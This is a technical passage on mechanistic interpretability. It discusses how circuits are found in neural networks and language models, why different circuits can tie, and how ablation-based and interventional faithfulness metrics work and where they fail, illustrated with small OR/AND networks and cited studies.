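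Other changes to training did not solve the problem. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but it raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400 and the total per network from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower loss did not reduce the number of circuits or readings either, so imperfect learning of the gates does not fully explain the ties.

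The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s and had layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. The researchers could not enumerate its circuits, so they searched only the part from the first three-neuron layer to the output, using the activations that the earlier layers produced on the training images. That part contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier layers, including those layers kept whole, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. But the circuits that keep the earlier layers whole retain nearly all of the network's neurons, and the experiment did not determine how many smaller circuits would also pass.

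### Repeated searches in language models

A language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate. Even Pythia-70m, an open model that is tiny by current standards, has 1,324 edges between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. These edges have 2^1324 possible subsets, a number with 399 digits. Researchers instead repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the circuits it returns. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have a Jaccard index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

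Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, made such comparisons in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They tested the models on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the year-completion task "Greater-Than". Their main search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which is much faster than patching them one at a time. They varied the prompts in three ways and measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

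| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random resamples of one dataset, with repeats allowed | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Just resampling the same prompts changed a large part of the circuit. But the rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

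Some of this variation comes from the models themselves. When Méloux and colleagues patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, an edge's effect varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Gradient-based estimates were noisier, with standard deviations often above the mean. A search that averages such scores over a limited set of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges can easily return a different circuit each time.

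It is harder to tell whether the varying circuits are equally good. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard values sometimes formed separate clusters, which Méloux and colleagues interpret as a sign that several incompatible circuits satisfy the search equally well. But the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average. If they had all matched the model, their differences would show that several circuits are equally good, but because they matched it poorly, the differences may only reflect a noisy search.

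Changing the search settings gives a better example of a tie. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19, and another returned a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared only three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The IOI results from the same model need more cautious interpretation. Circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all had an error of 0.69, so they were equally faithful only in that each disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts.

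The choice of method may also have lowered the circuits' measured faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task. ACDC is a slower method that tests each edge by patching it and removes it if the model's output distribution barely changes. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits got 88% of answers right, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size got 2%.

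### Rival mechanisms and variants of one mechanism

Two different circuits need not be rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. {A} and {B} are incompatible by this definition, even though the path through A and the path through B are each enough to produce the OR network's behaviour. They conflict only if each circuit is claimed to be the only one that produces the behaviour, and both of those claims are false.

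The differences between readings of the XOR circuits also vary in size. Calling a neuron NAND rather than NOR assigns it a different step in the calculation, while calling it "v AND NOT u" rather than "NOT u" changes only its output for a combination of u and v that no input produces. The count of 45,543 includes both kinds of difference, so it is not the number of substantially different algorithms.

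Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. Each prompt listed five words followed by a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one frequency band, meaning they were about equally common in the model's training data. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits, and tested every circuit on prompts from all five conditions.

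| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own. Repeating the search within a single band also changed the edges without changing performance. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches, yet a circuit from one search performed as well on another search's test prompts as on its own. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models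 copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

One large exception is not visible in the averages. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and tended to include the edges that the common-word circuits used. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports that explanation. The rare-word circuits there were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Even so, a common-word circuit cannot fully replace a rare-word circuit on the copying task.

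A negative result of this kind is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs. In six trained models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests detected differences in both the function and the structure of the circuits. The tests could still miss small effects in the copying experiment, and they did not examine whether the models treat rare and common words differently at particular token positions or in individual features.

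How researchers run a circuit also affects how many circuits seem to pass. Many studies preserve every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with preserving only the selected edges. In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all five conditions scored 0.12 when only those edges were preserved, and 0.85 higher when the other outgoing edges of the same components were also preserved. The more permissive test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect and hide real differences between circuits.

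Good performance across conditions does not show that circuits share a mechanism. In the OR network, {A} and {B} would pass any such test perfectly, although they have no nodes in common. Testing only the edges that circuits share is more informative. The part common to {A} and {B} is the empty circuit, which fails. In the Pythia models, the edges common to all five conditions, tested alone, retain 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model.

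Adding the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model from 160M parameters upwards. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared computation. But a majority vote can also succeed when there are two separate paths. If three of five searches in the OR network returned {A} and two returned {B}, the majority circuit would be {A}, which has no error.

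The attention heads are stronger evidence for a single mechanism. Language models are thought to copy with "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern are in the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions. The main copying heads therefore make the circuits look like variants of one mechanism, but the low score of the shared edges suggests that information can take several routes between components.

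## Ablation-based faithfulness: between observation and intervention

When a paper reports that a circuit in a language model is, say, 87% faithful, the number is usually an ablation-based score. It measures the share of the full model's performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit.

This is a mixed kind of evidence. As in an observational test, the researcher compares only outputs. But the circuit's output comes from altering the full model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* writes it as

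F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside C,

where "do" is the standard notation for setting a value by force and ã is the replacement value. The score therefore answers a question about an intervention: what would the model output on x if its environment held these values?

Ablation-based faithfulness is a narrow test because the experimenter changes only activations outside the circuit. The experimenter doesn't set values inside it to check whether the model responds as the explanation predicts, so a circuit can get a perfect score even if the account of what its parts do is wrong. A low score is also ambiguous, because the circuit may lack an important component or its components may work badly with the replacement values.

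### The share of performance recovered

The usual formula is the one introduced earlier,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average score on the task. Suppose that, measured by logit difference, the full model scores 3.0, the model with everything ablated scores 0.2, and the circuit scores 2.6. Its faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86.

The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit scored 3.4, its faithfulness would be 1.14, which can happen when ablation removes components that work against the right answer. If it scored below 0.2, its faithfulness would be negative. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an IOI circuit that scored −0.12 on the same type of prompt used to find it.

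The baseline m(∅) depends on the replacement values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses average activations, while Hanna and colleagues use activations from a corrupted run. With activations from a corrupted run, ablating everything makes the model behave as it does on the corrupted prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", after which the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

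Suppose the logit difference in favour of "are" is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. A circuit with no preference between the verbs scores 0, so its faithfulness is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5 when the corrupted score is the baseline. If the baseline were 0, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 0. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance, which here requires a logit difference of only 2.1. Faithfulness percentages from papers that use different baselines are therefore not comparable.

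Averaging can also hide failures. Consider a circuit and a model with these scores on two inputs:

| | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Circuit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit's faithfulness is 3/3 = 1, although the circuit does not match the model on either input. The ratios for the individual inputs are 3 and 0.6, which average 1.8. Only the average absolute gap between circuit and model, which is 2, shows plainly that the circuit is wrong on both inputs.

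*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the same problem in the IOI circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The circuit's discoverers had averaged the logit differences before taking a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points.

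### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The IOI study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), also introduced three criteria that researchers still use to judge circuits. It proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

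Let F(C) be the average logit difference when circuit C runs with the heads outside it ablated, and let "\ K" mean that the researcher also ablates a set of nodes K. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every node v in the circuit, there is some set K of other nodes in the circuit such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

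The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 (13%) lower, which gives the 87% figure. The experiments behind that figure left every MLP intact, so it describes the 26 heads working with all of the model's MLPs. When the researchers ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

Wang and colleagues introduced completeness after a surprising result. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They illustrate the problem with two identical circuits joined by an OR, which is the structure of the OR network. With the environment at 0, the path through A is faithful. When X = 1 and K = {A}, ablating A leaves the circuit empty, with an output of 0, while the full model still outputs 1 through B. This gap of 1 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

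The same network shows why minimality also involves a set K. In the circuit {A, B}, ablating A alone changes nothing and could make A look unnecessary, but ablating A once B is ablated lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same is true of B, so both nodes pass the minimality test.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test all of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one node at a time, choosing each node to widen the gap, and reached gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test. It did better on minimality, since every node changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some subset K.

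A worse circuit would have scored better on faithfulness alone. A simpler version, without the backup heads or the heads that make the correct name less likely, fell short of the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the complete proposed circuit. Ablating random sets or classes of heads showed more easily that the simpler version was incomplete.

Later papers often reduce completeness to a single test. Arora and colleagues ablate the whole circuit, leave the rest of the model intact, and use the resulting score in place of m(C) in the normalised formula. A score of 0 is best, because it means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour. Apart from the scaling, this is the IOI criterion with K equal to the entire circuit. In the OR network, the path through A alone scores 1, the worst score, and the circuit with both paths scores 0.

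Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures in a subject–verb agreement task. The single test makes such comparisons practical, but it could miss failures like those of the IOI circuit, which researchers found only by searching for subsets that would expose them.

### What each kind of ablation assumes

Every choice of replacement value involves an assumption about the rest of the network. Zero ablation assumes that a component contributes nothing when its activation is zero. This may be false, because later components can come to rely on the component's average activation as a constant. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

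Mean ablation removes whatever varies across a reference set of prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Using it means assuming that the constant part is not part of the behaviour being studied, so the choice of reference set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve each head's information about grammar.

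Resample ablation uses values that the model does produce, but may combine them in a way that the model never does. The method also relies on the other prompt's information being harmless. An activation from a sentence about different people may favour a wrong name instead of being neutral between the names.

The two gate networks show how much these assumptions matter. Let X be 0 or 1 equally often, and let m be the share of inputs on which the output equals X. The normalised faithfulness of the path through A is then:

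| Replacement value | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value from a randomly chosen input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With random replacement, the path gives the correct output for three-quarters of the inputs and the empty circuit for half, so faithfulness is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 in both networks. The score therefore does not distinguish a network in which either path is enough from one that needs both. Mean ablation would set B to 0.5, an input for which neither gate has a defined output.

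The replacement value can even determine which edges belong to the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its weights were compiled from a written program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. One attention head uses only the positional information carried by its edge from the input, and that information is the same in every text. The circuit must therefore include the edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with identical information.

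An earlier evaluation found that three search methods failed to recover the correct circuit. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it, while the list of correct edges assumed zero ablation. Miller and colleagues rebuilt the list using resample ablation and made all three methods work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict that a name comes next should use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits a researcher who takes that prediction for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

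### How much the score depends on the method

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identified. The others are how finely to divide the model into components; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to act on the circuit or its environment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

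They then re-evaluated the IOI circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating every token position, including those that the circuit's specification kept, lowered it.
- Using more prompts to compute the averages raised it.
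- Scores also differed between the two orders in which the names can appear.

The version that best represented the original hypothesis ablated edges at specific token positions, and its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen such a result, they would have had less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different edges.

These results are from 2024 and concern a small model, but the problem does not depend on model size. Shared benchmarks such as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) can remove some of the variation by standardising how researchers evaluate methods for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, a fast gradient-based method, performs best on MIB among methods for scoring components. A common procedure makes such comparisons fairer, but the results still depend on its replacement values.

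### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Even if the exact percentage depends on the method, the score might still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits, so that neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first was its KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with zero, mean or resample ablation. The second was agreement, measured as how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts. For the year-completion task Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. The agreement test always used resample ablation, with activations from three other prompts. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better KL score has the lower agreement.

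In the first experiment, the researchers used no search method. They altered published circuits by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of them for components outside the circuit. They did this on four tasks with trained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than, and on ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models with known mechanisms. With resample ablation, the KL score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks. Switching to zero ablation raised the rate for Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%. In the misranked pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

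The second experiment used circuits from four search methods. Two of them, ACDC and EAP-IG, appeared earlier. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep through optimisation. On the language-model tasks, the KL score misranked the following shares of pairs found by the same method:

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
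| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric did not solve the problem. With resample ablation, scores based on logit differences misranked 16.4% of pairs across the four methods, and scores based on probability differences misranked 17.6%.

The misrankings in the resample column are less serious than they look, because the preferred circuit was worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. With 100 prompts, one point is a single prompt, and many of these pairs were nearly tied. Some reversals are also to be expected because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. The large losses came mainly from zero ablation, particularly in the first experiment.

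Using agreement as the standard of comparison is also a problem, because agreement is itself an ablation-based score. It favors circuits that work well with resampled activations, which may explain part of the increase in misranking under mean and zero ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Their experiments show that reasonable ablation-based scores rank circuits differently, but do not establish which circuit is closer to the mechanism.

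Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to "context distortion". The components in a circuit still receive inputs from the rest of the model, and replacing those inputs changes how the components behave. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same set corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the new ones. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

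This is good evidence that the replacement values affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they made it wrong, because a search with 50 attempts might also overturn many correct rankings. The restored activations may also supply information that a circuit could not compute by itself, as Geng and colleagues note, so the procedure is not a better faithfulness score.

### Validating circuits in weight-sparse models

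Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

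For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 or less, freezing every other node at its mean activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues validated the circuits in two ways. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved task performance, and freezing only the circuit severely damaged it. The second test guards against the error that {A} illustrates in the OR network, where the behaviour persists without the proposed circuit.

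They also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model decides how many brackets are needed to close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake. This is stronger evidence for the proposed algorithm than a good ablation score, because the prediction depended on what the circuit computes and the test used the intact model.

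Two details limit what the ablation results show. The search aimed for low task loss, which is not the same as agreement with the full model. The pruned models were also often badly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled and shifted the final logits before measuring the loss. The measured performance therefore reflects both the circuit and this correction, and the researchers write that it is unclear whether the correction is principled in general.

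Gao and colleagues also accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, requires among other things that a node outside the circuit can take any value it had during training without harming performance. Their circuits do not fully meet that standard. They defend mean ablation against three objections:

- It can put the model in an unnatural state. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on nodes that it supposedly does not need, and that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than help it.
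- It can affect the score unpredictably. They expect this to add noise and make circuits look worse on average, so it is unlikely to make them look too good.
- It can remove variation that the model needs. They reply that ablating the circuit destroys performance, which makes it less likely that something important lies outside.

The first two replies are reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but less convincing for one found by a search. A search compares many candidates under the same replacement values and keeps those that score best, so even rare cases in which the replacement helps can end up in the result. Geng and colleagues found misrankings under mean ablation, which suggests that this concern is real, although their models were not weight-sparse.

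Gao and colleagues compare mean ablation with patching between paired prompts. One of their tasks asks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact throughout the model. A circuit can then score well without the components that copy the name to the end of the text. Mean ablation freezes those components at their average over the training data, which removes the name, so the circuit has to include them. In early experiments, patching gave good scores more easily, but the circuits were less satisfactory as explanations. A higher score may only mean that the ablation left more of the necessary information in place.

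### Testing a circuit against chance

A faithfulness of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, addresses this with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits deliberately built into a model met all three criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

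A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects if the data would be very unlikely under it. For circuits, the null hypotheses can take these forms:

- Preservation: on a random prompt, the circuit is as likely to outscore the full model as to fall below it. Rejecting this shows that the circuit differs systematically from the model, so here a good circuit is one for which the null hypothesis survives.
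- Localisation: ablating the circuit does no more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. Rejecting this rules out the possibility that any equally large cut would have been as harmful.
- Minimality: removing a given component matters no more than removing one that is known to be irrelevant. Rejecting this for every component rules out padding.
- Comparison with random circuits: the circuit is no more faithful than a random circuit of the same size. Rejecting this rules out size alone as the reason for a high score.

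For the last of these, a researcher might draw 999 random circuits and find that 9 of them do at least as well as the candidate. Including the candidate in the count gives a p-value of 10/1,000, or 0.01, so the researcher would reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

Passing the preservation test is weak evidence that a circuit matches the model. Suppose half the prompts resemble the first input in the averaging example and half resemble the second. The circuit scores higher than the model on the first half and lower on the second, so the null hypothesis is exactly true even though the circuit doesn't match the model on any prompt.

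Comparisons with random circuits can also fail in the opposite way. In the OR network with the environment at 0, {A} is enough to produce the behaviour, but it cannot beat a random circuit of the same size because the only other one, {B}, does equally well.

In a large network, outperforming randomly altered circuits is usually too easy a test. The version of the IOI circuit that Geng and colleagues used has 963 edges and agrees with GPT-2 small on 99% of prompts. Randomly replacing 20% of those edges reduced average agreement to 66%, and replacing 75% reduced it to 48%, about what guessing between the two names would give. So a circuit can do far better than chance even when many others do about as well. EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of exactly the same size, and their average agreement with the model was 98%.

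## Interventional faithfulness: the same response to internal changes

An explanation of how a circuit works implies what should happen when someone edits the circuit, and interventional faithfulness tests those implications. A researcher makes corresponding edits in the full model and in the circuit, then checks whether the two outputs change in the same way. Ablation-based scores, by contrast, come from editing the rest of the model and leaving the circuit unchanged.

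### Matching edits in two systems

Let I be a stated family of interventions on the full model, such as "set P to 0", and let τ be a rule that translates each intervention i into an edit of the circuit. Write f_M(x; i) for the full model's output on x under intervention i, and f_C(x; τ(i)) for the circuit's output under the translated edit. The circuit is interventionally faithful over I and D if

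f_M(x; i) − f_M(x) = f_C(x; τ(i)) − f_C(x) for every i in I and every x in D.

In practice, researchers allow a tolerance, as they do when they compare outputs without any edits.

The small network Z = P + Q has a circuit that runs through P and holds Q at its mean of 3. On x = 3, the model outputs 10 and the circuit outputs 9. Setting P to 0 lowers both outputs by 6, and any other edit to P also changes both by the same amount. The circuit is therefore interventionally faithful for edits to P, even though its outputs differ from the model's on inputs 1 and 3. It is not faithful for edits to Q. Setting Q to 0 lowers the model's output from 10 to 6, but the circuit's output stays at 9 because the circuit holds Q at 3.

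Some tests compare the outputs after the edit instead of the changes. For a circuit that is already observationally faithful, this makes no difference.

The translation rule τ needs more care. When the circuit is a subgraph of the model, an obvious rule is to translate an edit to a shared node into the same edit in the circuit, and an edit to a node outside the circuit into no edit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post in the series that enumerated the XOR circuits, explains that the enumeration used this rule provisionally and warns that a natural rule is not necessarily correct.

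One reason is that the same node can have different normal values in the two systems. Suppose the hand-sized network has an extra node H = P + Q just before the output, and a researcher wants to give H the value it takes when x = 1. That value is 4 in the full model but 5 in the circuit, where P is 2 and Q is fixed at 3. The circuit therefore matches the model if "the same edit" means writing 4 into both systems, but not if it means writing each system's own value, which gives outputs of 4 and 5.

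A node may also share its function with nodes outside the circuit. If a model stores a quantity as the sum of two neurons and the circuit contains only one of them, setting that neuron to 0 removes part of the quantity from the model, but the same edit to the circuit removes all information about how the quantity varies across inputs.

### The OR network under five questions

Three circuits tied in the OR network when the only question was what the network outputs given X. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* breaks the tie by adding questions about edits to A and B. Suppose a test contains the original question and four new ones, do(A=0), do(A=1), do(B=0) and do(B=1), each weighted 1/5. X is 1 with probability 1/2, and nodes outside a circuit stay at 0.

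The full model outputs Y = A OR B. If A is set to 0, the output is B, which equals X; if A is set to 1, the output is 1 whatever X is. Edits to B have the same effects. The circuit {A} outputs the value of A, so edits to A determine its output and edits to B don't change it. The reverse is true of {B}. The empty circuit always outputs 0.

| Question | Full model | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
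| No edit | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| do(A=0) | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| do(A=1) | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| do(B=0) | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| do(B=1) | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected error | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

An answer of 0 or 1 where the model gives X, or of X where the model gives 1, is wrong for one of the two inputs, so its error is 0.5. An answer of 0 where the model gives 1 is always wrong. The expected errors are therefore:

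- {A}: (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.2
- {B}: (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.2
- {A, B}: 0
- ∅: (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7

The circuit {A} gives wrong predictions for two interventions. Under do(A=0), it predicts that the behaviour will disappear, but the path through B preserves it. Under do(B=1), it predicts no effect, but B alone can switch the output on.

{A, B} is now the only circuit with no error, and different positive weights would change the size of the errors but not which circuit is best. The replacement value no longer affects which circuit is best either. If nodes outside the circuit stay at 1 instead of 0, {A} and {B} each have an error of 0.3 and {A, B} still has none. The AND network gives the same results with 0 and 1 swapped.

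However, {A, B} is the full model, so it passes every test of this kind by definition. The useful result is that no smaller circuit passes. In a large network, a researcher hopes instead to find a small circuit that passes under many edits.

### What more questions can do

An explanation is perfect for a test if it answers every question in the test correctly. Adding questions can eliminate perfect explanations but cannot create new ones, because any explanation that is perfect for the longer test was already perfect for the shorter one. For the same reason, dropping questions can never resolve a tie between perfect explanations. In the OR example, which starts from a three-way tie, adding do(A=0) eliminates {A}, and then adding do(A=1) eliminates {B}.

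The rule covers only perfect explanations. If every candidate makes some errors, as is usual in trained networks, adding questions can change which one has the lowest error or even create a tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that a test covering more kinds of edits needs more data to estimate the errors accurately.

Knowing which edits to add is harder. In the OR network, the diagram makes it obvious which edits separate the circuits. In a large network, nobody knows this in advance, and a set of edits that looks reasonable may fail to separate them. Suppose the OR network had a third path, C, that also copies X. The circuit {A, B} would then correctly predict the result of setting any single node to 0, because another path always remains. Setting both A and B to 0 would reveal the circuit's error, since the model would still output X through C while the circuit would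 output 0.

Testing every combination of edits in a language model is as infeasible as enumerating its circuits. Some paths also depend on context. If the path through B works only when a second input W is 1, a researcher who tests only inputs with W = 0 could edit A and B in every possible way without finding an error in the circuit {A}.

### Editing the XOR circuits

Input-output tests had failed to distinguish circuits #34 and #44, two of the enumerated XOR circuits, so the experimenters edited internal values. In the next round, they varied where they made the edit and how unusual the new value was.

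For a node inside the circuit, they made the same edit in the full model and the circuit and compared the changes in output. For a node outside the circuit, they edited only the full model. If the circuit fully explains the behaviour, the nodes it leaves out do not matter, so the model's output should stay roughly the same. The edits used both normal values, drawn from the range the node takes on ordinary inputs, and extreme values well outside that range.

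| | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Node inside the circuit | #34 followed the model slightly more closely than #44 | Most circuits passed |
| Node outside the circuit | Little effect on the output, so both passed | Every circuit failed |

Setting values inside the circuit to extremes was uninformative, probably because each neuron uses a tanh function. Its output flattens near 1 or −1 when the input is far from zero; tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(6) is about 0.99999. After a large enough edit, the later neurons in both systems therefore give nearly the same outputs, even if the circuits differ. A network with another activation function might behave differently.

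Circuit #34 had the higher average score across the four conditions, but the experimenters did not consider the gap large enough to be conclusive. The average also makes the evidence look broader than it is, since #34's advantage came mainly from normal edits inside the circuit. Both circuits had similar results in the other conditions.

The failures outside the circuit concerned them more. They concluded that the boundary "leaks", meaning that nodes left out of the explanation still influence the behaviour. They suggested, for example, that small rounding errors, which vary with the hardware, could spread from outside a circuit and change what it does. Their results do not support that example, because small changes are closer to the normal edits, which had little effect, than to the extreme edits that broke the circuits.

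### Values the network never takes

A circuit that explains ordinary runs could fail under extreme edits for an irrelevant reason. If a node never takes the value 50 on any real input, the model's response to 50 may have nothing to do with how it ordinarily produces the behaviour.

The objection also applies to milder edits. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining normal values can produce an abnormal state. Suppose two neurons only ever take pairs of values on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 1) run gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They also compared three common methods of editing language models, and all three produced activations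 whose distribution differed measurably from the natural one.

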